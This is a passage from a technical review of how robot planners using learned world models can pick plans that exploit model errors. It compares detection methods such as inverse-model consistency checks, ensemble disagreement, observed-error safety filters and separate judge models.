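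*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had earlier used single actions in a check of this kind, and reported improvements with four world models on six tasks. When a model predicts a new state after every action, the two methods test for the same thing. When it predicts one only after each block of five actions, penalising single actions also penalises good plans for details that the states do not determine.

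For a plan $a$ with $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\right\|^2$$

where $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ are consecutive predicted states, $g$ is the inverse network and $s(a_t)$ is the planned sum for the block. The planner then adds this mismatch, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted cost and ranks its candidates by the total. To find the weight, it divides the standard deviation of the predicted costs in the current round by that of the mismatches, which puts the two on the same scale. It then multiplies the result by a constant, $\beta$, which sets the strength of the check. The world model itself stays unchanged. Training the inverse network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and the check added at most 3.1% to the planning time on these tasks.

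The check only has to rank working plans above adversarial ones, which it can do without identifying adversarial plans with certainty. A working plan ranks higher if the difference in mismatch, multiplied by its weight, exceeds the model's mistaken difference in predicted cost. On Wall the difference was usually large enough, and the share of problems that the planner solved and then lost fell from 52% to 10%.

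### Why a network trained on the same data adds information

The inverse network is far from independent of the world model, because it learns from the same recordings and uses the same encoder. It helps because it predicts something different from different inputs. The world model has to predict the result of the planned actions, which may be unlike anything in the recordings. The inverse network receives only the predicted states, which the search has made look ordinary, and estimates which actions usually connect such states.

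According to *Self-Improving World Models via Asymmetric Forward-Inverse Consistency*, a related reason is that predicting a complete new state is often harder than verifying that an action could lead to it. The inverse network should still learn separately from the encoder. *FICReg* warns that training them together may let them adapt to each other and learn shortcuts. It trains its inverse network on real transitions, then freezes it before using it to judge predictions.

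On Wall, the data fault probably helped the check, because the faulty positions contradicted the images and gave the check a mismatch to detect. In the recordings, an agent that moves ten units in the image has actions that add up to five. If a plan calls for ten units of action to cover the same distance, the predicted image does not match the plan.

Two models trained on the same data can agree even where that data has a gap. The robot that learned to push boxes only on dry concrete has a world model which predicts that a push at 1 m/s will move the box 10 cm. An inverse network trained on the same recordings estimates that a 10 cm slide came from a push at 1 m/s. The two speeds match, so the check approves the push on the wet floor.

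### Results across models, tasks and planners

Wall is an extreme case. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and measured the share of problems that each planner solved in some round but failed with its final plan, which they call the adversarial rate. Some combinations use MPPI, a planner that averages all its candidates, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

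| World model and task | Planner | Solved in some round | Then lost | Success | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
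| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. DINO-WM appears at both ends of the table, so a model can be safe to search on one task and not on another. A developer can check whether a model is safe on a given task by executing the plans from every round on about 50 problems, if a simulator is available or failures do no harm.

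The check raised success in all seven combinations with a high rate, and the gain was significant in five. It brought no significant gain in the other six, and success fell in five of those. Penalizing mismatches can steer the search away from good plans, and when there are few bad plans, removing them does little to offset that harm. The researchers recommend against adding the check to planners that produce few bad plans.

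The gain on Reacher was small, probably because its actions are turning forces on an arm's joints, and the effects of these forces do not simply add up over a block as movements do. A broader limit, which Chu and colleagues describe, is that inverse models make more errors at the edges of the training data, where the world model most needs checking.

The mismatch is part of the cost that the planner minimises, so the planner can also find bad plans that have a small mismatch. On Wall, doubling the number of search rounds lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%. The longer search may have found plans that both networks misjudge. Success changed little on Cube and TwoRoom. Still, once a planner has used the check to choose a plan, a small mismatch is weaker evidence that the plan will work.

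### Errors of search and errors of the model

Some failures occur because the search misses good plans, rather than because the model overrates bad ones. Yin and colleagues, who divided failures into search error and model error (see the first section), found one reason the search misses them. In their recordings from PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped object, the five actions in each action block are usually similar. The standard planner draws each of the five independently, so they partly cancel out and the planner rarely tries a large movement in one direction. Drawing one action per block and repeating it cut the failures on Wall and PointMaze from 70 to 18, and on PushT from 65 to 43.

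Their definition of search error also includes plans that the model overrates, if another planner using the same model would avoid them. They measured this with a planner that executes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. On PushT, repeating the actions lowered its successes from 52 to 34 out of 96. In a sample of 24 tasks, about a third of its planned movements left the range of the training data, and the actual cost was typically four times the predicted cost. The cross-entropy method returns an average of its best plans, and its predicted and actual costs stayed close when it repeated actions in the same way. Most failures in the main comparison came from the search, but this does not show that the model's predictions were right.

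*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies individual failures by having the planner's model predict the cost of a plan known to work. If that cost is lower than the predicted cost of every candidate it is compared with, the search missed a plan that the model would have ranked first. Otherwise, the model rated at least one candidate as highly as the working plan, or higher.

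The search caused 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM on PushT, and 19 of 25 failures on Wall. This is compatible with the adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues found on Wall, because a model can give a failing plan a lower cost than a working plan from an earlier round, and give an even lower cost to a third plan that the search never tried.

On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, none of the 67 failures with DINO-WM met the test for a search failure. The scoring rule worked well on the images that the simulator actually reached, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but its AUROC was 0.54 on the model's predictions of those images. A checking model with better predictions could therefore use the same rule to catch many of these failures.

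Another test is closer to what a checking model would do. For each of 168 Metaworld tasks, the researchers retrieved 30 short action sequences from human-designed or recorded demonstrations of similar movements. In 95% of the tasks, at least one of the 30 worked. The planner's model picked a working sequence in 50% of the tasks with DINO-WM and 52% with JEPA-WM, compared with 45% for a random choice. Averaging the 30 sequences, without any model, solved 76%. Much of that advantage came from placing the robot's hand correctly, and the retrieval had used the hand's goal position.

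Jia and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by the size of the model's errors. They write the predicted cost as the real cost plus an error, $c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$. Suppose that the errors average zero, have a typical size $\sigma$ and do not depend on the real costs. If a planner picks the lowest predicted cost from $N$ fixed candidates, then on average

$$c_{\text{real}}(\text{chosen}) - c_{\text{real}}(\text{best}) \le 2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

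With 9,000 candidates, the right-hand side is about $8.5\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is small compared with the differences between good and bad plans, the planner picks nearly the best candidate it has, and a failure means it had no good one. If $\sigma$ is large, the winning plan's score may be mostly error. The cross-entropy method does not use a fixed set of candidates, so the bound is only a guide to its behavior.

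The experiments broadly fit this account. With DINO-WM, searching four times as many candidates raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. The pattern was less clear with JEPA-WM. Storing the DINO-WM predictor's numbers with only 4 bits made it less accurate, and the share of failures that came from the model's ranking rose from 22% to 91% on the same PushT tasks.

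### What replanning repairs

Most benchmarks let the planner observe the result of its first plan and try again, and report only whether it eventually succeeds. This can hide many bad plans. In the study by Tian and colleagues, the round-trip check raised the share of problems solved by the first plan from 54% to 66% on the standard version of Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds. After a second plan, the share was 88% without the check and 89% with it, so the final results barely show the improvement. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

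Yin and colleagues counted failures after each plan. On Wall and PointMaze, the standard planner had failed in 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan and in only 33 after its third. On PushT, the failures of one model, DDP-WM, fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150.

Replanning works when the agent can still reach the goal after a failed plan, for example from the wrong side of a wall. It would not help the robot whose first push sends the box over the edge of the loading dock. For tasks like that, the relevant measure of safety is the failure rate of the first plan, and a high success rate with replanning is a poor guide to it.

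## Experiments with several world models trained in the same way

The easiest way to obtain more models for judging a plan is to repeat the training that produced the planner's own model. The resulting models form an ensemble and often differ only in their random starting values and the sample or order of their training data. If they predict different outcomes for the same plan, at least some must be wrong. Researchers therefore use the spread of the predictions, called disagreement, as a measure of uncertainty. Three studies from 2026 tested whether disagreement rises when the predictions get worse, and found that it often doesn't.

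### From disagreement to a penalty, a stop signal or a veto

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced an influential method called PETS. It learns from recorded transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. To train five networks on $N$ transitions, they gave each network its own training set by picking $N$ transitions at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the recordings and repeats others. The five networks make nearly the same predictions where recordings are plentiful, but their predictions differ more far from any recording, because there is no data there to constrain them. PETS scores a plan by simulating it many times with different networks and averaging the rewards.

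Later methods use the spread more directly. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, calculate the largest gap between any two members' predictions for a state $s$ and an action $a$:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\left\| f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\right\|$$

A gap above a threshold is a stop signal. The simulated rollout then ends in an artificial state with a large negative reward, so a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that trains on these rollouts learns to stay away from unfamiliar situations. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a penalty instead. They subtract an uncertainty estimate $u$ from the reward $r$:

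$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for the next state, but disagreement between members can replace it, as in the penalty that improved planning on Wall.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, turn disagreement into a veto. Their filter, UNISafe, uses $K$ networks that each predict a probability distribution $\hat f_k$ for the next latent state, and calculates

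$$D(z,a) = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\hat f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H\left(\hat f_k\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all members predict the same wide distribution, the two terms cancel, so $D$ excludes randomness that the members agree about. The threshold comes from held-out recordings and lies above the value of $D$ for most familiar transitions. UNISafe treats a state above the threshold as a failure, just as it treats a toppled tower of blocks. When the robot's next action would make a failure unavoidable, a fallback policy overrides that action.

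The older methods, MOReL and MOPO, worked well in favourable conditions. They learned to control simulated walking and running bodies, which a short list of joint angles and speeds describes completely, and the physics in the tests was the same as in the recordings. In this setting, MOReL achieved the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of body and data, but its performance depended heavily on what the data covered. On a four-legged body, it scored 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with recordings of random movements. MOPO did less well on recordings with little variety in the actions.

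The theorems for both methods require a reliable upper limit on the model's error. In practice, each method uses a signal from the ensemble instead, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their signal has no theoretical guarantee.

### Why a shared error leaves no trace

Suppose the true outcome is $y$. Each member's prediction can be written as

$$f_i = y + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own. The gap between two members is then

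$$f_i - f_j = e_i - e_j$$

The shared error $b$ cancels out however large it is, so disagreement is a good guide to the total error only if $b$ is small or tends to grow with the individual errors.

Five models of the warehouse box, all trained on dry concrete, might predict slides between 9.8 and 10.3 cm for a push at 1 m/s. On the wet floor the box slides 51 cm, so each model is wrong by about 41 cm, although their predictions differ by at most half a centimetre. For a push at 3 m/s, faster than any in the recordings, the predictions might range from 70 to 110 cm (92 cm would be right on a dry floor). Comparing the models' predictions would therefore reveal that the push is unfamiliar, but not that the floor is.

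### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Errors can also go undetected during a long rollout. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of model behind Dreamer, a widely used system that learns a latent world model from images. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state. For each trained model, they chose ten starting states with very low ensemble disagreement and ten with very high disagreement, and generated 50-step rollouts. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions with those in the rollouts.

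Error accumulated in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement between the models stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it began high but soon fell to the same level, probably because the rollouts drift towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well, whatever the real body would do. By contrast, when an ensemble for a similar running body worked directly on joint positions and speeds, its predictions became unstable after an unfamiliar start and disagreement stayed high.

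UNISafe gives an example of this drift with a simulated car whose recordings never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted a path into this area, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. The rest of the rollout looked ordinary, so it gave no cause for disagreement within the ensemble. Disagreement can still reveal the jump, which is why UNISafe measures it for each combination of state and action and not for the predicted state alone. For the same reason, a filter that stops at the first alarm should work better than one that averages disagreement over the rollout. Neither filter would help with rollouts that start in a familiar state and go wrong gradually.

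Berger and colleagues also found that the model systematically overestimated rewards during these rollouts. The familiar regions seem to coincide with successful behaviour, since the data collected during training contains more and more of the policy's successes. A planner that looks for high rewards and low disagreement could therefore favour plans whose rewards are overestimated. The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the growing errors. It comes from two-dimensional pictures of the latent space, and the researchers call it an observation, not a definitive finding.

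### Ranking errors near the training data and away from it

Disagreement might still rank predictions from more to less reliable, even if it doesn't measure the size of an error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this on a simulated running body with five predictors that share one frozen encoder. The encoder is DINOv2, a public image network whose weights stay fixed while the predictors learn. Spearman's $\rho$ compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

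Disagreement between the models ranked the prediction errors fairly well ($\rho = 0.678$) when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, which kept the body close to the training data. With random actions, $\rho$ was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080, which includes zero). In a further test that varied the starting situation and the actions separately, moving either one away from the training data weakened the ranking.

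Disagreement remained informative overall in two other families of world models, where $\rho$ was 0.776 and 0.417 over test cases that ranged from familiar to unfamiliar. Those figures average over both kinds of case, so they can't be compared directly with 0.027. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking for the five predictors but slightly worsened it for the other two families. Vakalis recommends using disagreement by default and retesting any such addition for each new family.

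The same study found a large error shared by all five predictors. Vakalis changed the running body's actions and checked how well each predictor forecast the effect on the body's speed five steps later. The forecasts explained between 0% and 6% of the variation in these effects, and all five predictors underestimated the effects despite their separate random starts. Encoded images of the real outcome explained about 39% of the variation, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation for the error.

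### When the floor becomes slippery

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble on almost the same problem as the warehouse box. They used DINO-WM, the published model from the Wall experiments, to push a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors with the same architecture and the same frozen DINOv2 encoder, each on its own random sample of 4,000 recordings. The predictors receive only the last three camera images, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions, so they have to find the block in the images.

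A separate network reads the block's position from a predicted latent state, so the researchers could measure errors in pixels. They ran 200 pairs of simulations, with each pair identical until they changed something in one of the two. The ensemble then predicted one step ahead from real images, so a lasting change could affect its input. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its normal level. "Observed error" is the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of the actual image.

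| Change | Physical error | Observed error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became almost three times worse while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. For the shove, disagreement had to be 1.00 because the ensemble made its prediction before any image showed the shove. But two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement was down to 0.74. It rose most, to 1.13, when the researchers changed the lighting but not the physics.

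Under normal conditions, the signal was somewhat useful for ranking physical errors, with $\rho = 0.56$ one step ahead, but this fell to 0.22 after 15 steps of a rollout. Disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, so the rollouts did not show the return to familiar states that Berger and colleagues saw, but the ranking still got worse.

Khan and Šiljak explain these results with a distinction from statistics between unfamiliar inputs and familiar inputs that now lead to different outcomes. Disagreement between the models responds to unfamiliar inputs, such as strange lighting. A slippery floor changes the outcome of an ordinary push, but the picture of the push looks much the same.

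### Why the predictors missed it

A slippery floor leaves evidence in the images because the block keeps moving after the pusher stops touching it. Khan and Šiljak checked whether the encoder loses this evidence. A small classifier that saw only the encoded images told slippery runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and their position reader located the block to within about 3 pixels, so the information reached the predictors.

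The researchers tested whether the predictors used motion by replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, where the block typically moved 46 pixels over the three images, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier images with images from another run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors use the earlier images, but they make little use of how the block moved from one to the next.

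The block's earlier motion added almost nothing to the models' predictions on the training data. All the recordings had the same friction, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and the next action were nearly enough to predict the result.

This may also explain why disagreement fell, although Khan and Šiljak did not test the idea. A predictor that ignores motion cannot distinguish a freely sliding block from an untouched block at rest. The block at rest is probably the easiest case to predict, and all three members would confidently predict that the block stays where it is.

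The three members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, and their prediction error was more than twice as high. The published model also ignored the block's motion in the same test, so the short training is not the cause of this problem. But the study covers only one task and one kind of world model.

### Would a more diverse ensemble help?

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, because members that don't represent a change cannot disagree about it. The argument holds for retrained copies. If every member uses only the current image and the planned action, their disagreement depends only on these too. When a wet and a dry floor produce the same image and the planner proposes the same action, the disagreement is then the same for both floors, whether the ensemble has three members or fifty.

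That conclusion does not extend to members that differ in other ways. If one model of the warehouse box had learned from wet floors and the others from dry ones, they would disagree about the same push even if none of them could detect whether the floor was wet. Their disagreement would stop the dangerous push, but it would also cause false alarms on dry days. A member that did follow the block's motion could avoid most of those false alarms, because it would contradict the others only when the block was sliding in a way they didn't expect.

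A different encoder might help as well, because sharing a frozen encoder gives the models a common cause of failure. When Khan and Šiljak changed the friction between pusher and block, a classifier detected the change with an AUROC of 0.88 from the raw images but only 0.60 from the encoded ones. No predictor trained on the encoded images can recover what the encoder has removed. Models from different builders would share this limit if they all used the same public encoder.

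Separate encoders may still not be enough. Vakalis tested three checkpoints of LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder and predictor together. On the running body, all three predicted the effects of actions worse than a model that always predicted no effect. On a second task, only one of three independently trained runs did worse than that model. Random starts therefore changed the severity of the error on the second task but not on the running body.

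Khan and Šiljak tested none of these more varied ensembles, but they list different encoders as a next step. They expect that training on several levels of friction would very likely fix this failure. They object more broadly that the next surprise will involve some other property that never varied during training. This objection also applies to a separately built checking model, unless its training happened to vary that property.

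### The error observed after acting

Disagreement compares predictions with each other, while the observed error compares a prediction with what happened. In the notation used above, the observed error is $f_i - y = b + e_i$, so it includes the shared error $b$, which cancels out of disagreement. This explains why the observed error doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement fell. After the 80-pixel shove, the observed error set off an alarm in 85% of runs.

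*When World Models Lie*, by Cao and Bansal, builds a safety filter on this signal. At each step, the filter measures the distance $e_t$ between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. It uses past distances to choose a radius $q_t$ that $e_t$ should exceed in only a share $\alpha$ of steps. It then finds the worst safety score among all latent states within this radius of the next prediction. If that score is too low, a fallback policy takes over. As long as the model predicts well, the radius stays small and the filter rarely interferes.

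The radius is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the past errors, and $\alpha_t$ changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the published settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, one error above the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and it takes four steps without such an error to undo that. A cap on the radius, set from earlier recordings, keeps it from growing so large that every action looks dangerous.

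Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe and two others. In one test, a simulated car drove through a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle when it used the other filters. The observed error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough for their filter to steer it around the obstacle.

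UNISafe did better in other tests. A simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, and the researchers disturbed the model's timing. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot because disagreement kept crossing the threshold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) similarly warns that UNISafe may keep a robot out of unfamiliar places that are safe.

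In the last test, a real robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin 480 times. When the arm jerked the dustpan suddenly, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. Disagreement can detect a sudden jerk because it is an unfamiliar action. When the model received camera images that were ten steps old, disagreement stayed low, and the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

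The drawback is that the error can be observed only after the robot has acted. In the warehouse, the box takes about 0.55 seconds to reach the edge after a push at 1 m/s on the wet floor. After 0.2 seconds, it is already 8 cm further than the model predicted. That leaves about a third of a second to catch the box, but this robot has already let go and can no longer stop it. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say that it offers no formal guarantee of safety.

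A gentle test push produces the error while it is still harmless, but the error is larger at higher speeds. At 0.5 m/s, the box slides about 10 cm further on the wet floor than the model predicts. This error grows with the square of the speed, so a filter with a fixed error radius would underestimate it at 1 m/s. The filter would allow for a slide of up to 20 cm, right at the safety limit, but the box would slide 51 cm.

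The measurement also depends on the encoder. If the encoder can't represent a change, the predicted and inferred states may agree even though the prediction was physically wrong. In Dreamer-type models, which Cao and Bansal used, the inferred state depends on both the prediction and the new image, so the observed error could be too small.

Khan and Šiljak point to a more ambitious use of the same evidence. Some legged robots estimate friction, load and terrain from about half a second of their own movements and adjust their steps. A warehouse robot that estimated friction from the test push would get about 0.1, and could correctly predict the 51 cm slide before making the stronger push.

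## Experiments in which a separately built model judges the plan

The most direct evidence would come from a planner that proposes actions using one world model while a second, separately trained model judges them. Few studies come close to this design, and in most of those, a policy that imitates demonstrations proposes the actions. That policy has no world model of its own, so the experiment compares having a judge with having none. Adding a judge often raises success, but none of these studies shows how much of the gain comes from the judge's independence.

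### Ranking a robot policy's proposals

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) present Generative Predictive Control in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*. They train a policy on human demonstrations and then leave it unchanged. The policy is partly random, so it can propose many action sequences for the same situation. A separate world model predicts the result of each proposal, and the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted reward.

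The policy and the world model learn from the same demonstrations. The world model also learns from exploration recordings, in which people or simple controllers disturb the objects at random without trying to complete the task.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated T-shaped block, scoring how well its final position overlapped the target. The policy alone scored 0.812. Choosing the best of 100 proposals raised the score to 0.898, the best of 1,000 to 0.932 and the best of 5,000 to 0.934. With the simulator itself in place of the world model, the score was 0.952, so the world model's errors lowered the score only slightly. The physics did not change between training and testing, so the experiment did not test how accurate the world model would be under new conditions, such as a wet floor.

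In a version of the task with camera images, choosing among 100 proposals raised the score from 0.642 to 0.739, but each decision took 11.7 seconds instead of 0.5. The researchers also compared a world model trained only on the policy's data with one that had the exploration recordings as well, which the policy did not share. Adding the recordings improved performance by about 10%, but it also made the world model more accurate, which could explain the whole gain. The recordings would not have helped in the warehouse either, because random pushes on a dry floor provide no data about unusual floors, even if the pushes themselves are unusual.

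A variant of the method adjusts each proposal step by step to increase its predicted reward. It scored up to 0.882 on the image task, but it makes the world model part of the planner, so a high predicted reward is no longer an independent check on the plan.

### Other reasons for success to rise

In *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy proposes five actions at each decision, and three world models each score all five. The system averages each action's three scores and subtracts their standard deviation, which penalises actions that the models disagree about. A small additional network then makes minor corrections.

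The three judges share a frozen image encoder, V-JEPA 2, which is different from the policy's. They were all trained on the same data, from simulations that restored the same starting state several times and carried out a different proposal each time. The data therefore included the results of actions the policy would not normally have chosen. The judges differ only in their random starting values.

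The table shows results on two collections of simulated robot tasks. KeyStone, an existing method that uses no world model, picks a proposal based on how well the proposals agree geometrically.

| | MetaWorld | CLIPort |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,500 | 1,800 |
| Success of the policy alone | 76.3% | 33.9% |
| Success with KeyStone | 78.2% | 34.6% |
| Success with the three judges | 78.6% | 36.8% |
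| Failures that the judges turned into successes | 213 | 92 |
| Successes that the judges turned into failures | 154 | 40 |

On MetaWorld, KeyStone achieved 48 of the 59 additional successes, so most of the gain did not require predicting consequences. The gain varied widely between tasks, and its 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of tasks, runs from −1.3 to 6.2 percentage points. Prediction mattered more on CLIPort. Without training on future observations, success fell to 33.8%, about the same as with no judge.

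Wang and colleagues also compared judges that shared an encoder with mixtures of two encoders. The mixtures reached 36.2% to 36.6% on CLIPort, compared with 36.7% for three V-JEPA 2 judges without the correcting network. The mixtures should have done better if sharing an encoder caused many joint errors. This is weak evidence against using different encoders, because the mixtures also differed in how many models they contained and how they combined them, and the highest and lowest scores differ by ten tasks out of 1,800. The researchers suspect that shared encoders and data led to correlated errors and some of the harmful choices.

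Such gains may also come from extra computation. *World-in-World* (2025), which compared world models in four interactive environments, found that more computation at decision time substantially improved performance. A fair test of a second model therefore has to give the planner's own model the same amount of computation.

A policy's proposals also limit what any judge can achieve by choosing among them. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit in 48 situations from simulated kitchen tasks, trying 16 proposed actions in each and letting the same policy finish the task. A random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time, while always choosing the best action would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. The choice of action affected whether the task succeeded in only six situations, and in ten others all 16 actions failed.

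A judge that only ranks proposals makes no difference when all of them fail. A judge with a veto could stop the robot, which might prevent an accident, but a benchmark that counts only completed tasks would not measure that benefit. Most of these studies therefore do not measure how well the judge prevents accidents, which is the main purpose of a safety check.

### Two models choosing from the same plans

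Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, had different world models score the same plans, then used a simulator to find out what each plan would do. In one example, two models each choose from the same 256 plans for pushing a T-shaped block. Neither chosen plan moves the block, and one has a better true score only because the pusher ends up closer to the block. Two models can thus rank different plans first even when neither plan is good.

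The full comparison covers 1,911 situations, with 256 plans in each, and 15 training runs. In each run, one model learned only from demonstrations, and another also learned from simulated variations in which Pandya added random noise to the demonstrated actions. The two models were almost equally accurate on the usual test, which is predicting the results of recorded actions in new demonstrations. But when they ranked the 256 plans, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.49 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

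The difference had a large effect on control. Both models scored variations on a policy's proposed actions, and Pandya measured the largest share of the target that the block covered at any point. Planning with the model trained only on demonstrations covered 44% of the target on average, and planning with the other model covered 78%. The policies covered about 72% without planning, so planning with the demonstration-only model was much worse than not planning. In another test, which involved opening a door, the policy alone succeeded in 98.6% of trials, but success fell to 79% or 88%, depending on the training data, when a separate world model chose among variations on its actions.

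In the block-pushing tests, the policy and the world model were parts of one network and used the same internal summary of the situation. Pandya also tried a separately trained world model. Average coverage hardly changed, but the share of attempts that covered more than 95% of the target rose by 12 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 18). Of all these results, this is the closest to a comparison between a judge that shares components with the planner and one that doesn't. However, the separate network also received different input, the numerical state without images, and it may simply have been more accurate at predicting the final, precise movements.

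Scoring the plans with the simulator raised average coverage by 12 points, even though the learned policy still proposed the plans. A better judge could therefore have helped, but this result does not show whether it would need to be independent or just more accurate.

### Testing policies inside video models

A separate world model can also test a policy before a real robot uses it. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), the policy proposes a short sequence of actions, a video model predicts what the robot's cameras would show, and the policy uses the predicted images to propose its next actions. This loop can run for many steps without moving a robot.

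Such a test can only be as reliable as the video model. *IRASim* (2024) trained one on three public collections of robot recordings and compared its predictions with real videos from the same collections. The model did not choose between plans in the main experiments, and the paper lists hallucination as a limitation. Policies often learn from the same public collections, and then neither the policy nor the model that tests it has been trained on situations missing from the recordings.

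*WorldArena* (2026) compares how policies perform inside world models with how they perform in a physical simulator. A strong correlation between the two would show that a world model ranks policies correctly, but not that it detects their dangerous plans. If all the policies fail on wet floors and the world model always predicts a dry floor, it can still rank the policies perfectly while missing all of those failures.

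Hou and colleagues describe how developers now use world models to train policies as well as to validate them. Some developers train the policy and the world model together. A policy trained inside a world model may learn to exploit that model's errors, which would make the model a poor judge of the policy even though the two are separate networks.

### Predictions that can only rule plans out

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a system that uses a model's predictions to discard plans but never to approve them. It was designed for tasks in which the agent cannot see everything at first, such as finding an apple, cooling it and putting it in a microwave.

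A language model proposes several plans and lists the preconditions of each, such as the microwave being open. The system keeps observed facts and predictions in separate lists. If a precondition is unknown, a second component, also based on language models, predicts whether it holds. The system discards any plan that conflicts with a confident prediction. If the prediction is uncertain or close to 50%, the agent has to go and look. A final check approves a plan only if every precondition has been observed or follows logically from observed facts.

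Qu proves a lower limit on the chance that an approved plan can be carried out:

$$P(\text{plan is feasible}) \ge 1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon(p)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of facts that the agent observed after the start, and $\varepsilon(p)$ is the highest chance that the observation of fact $p$ is wrong. If the agent made three observations, each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan has at least a 97% chance of being feasible. The formula leaves out the predictions because a wrong prediction can cause a good plan to be rejected but cannot cause a bad one to be approved.

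Suppose the warehouse robot's planner lists a dry floor as a precondition. A model trained only on dry floors will confidently predict that the floor is dry, so its prediction isn't an independent check. The robot still has to observe the floor itself before it pushes the box.

This works only if someone or something identified the precondition. The theorem assumes that a plan is feasible whenever the observed facts are correct and the final check approves it. If the planner never lists a dry floor as a precondition, the robot won't check for it, and this assumption fails. The theorem also doesn't cover whether carrying out the plan is safe. Qu acknowledges that the system may also consistently misread what it sees, as a camera might misread a thin film of water.

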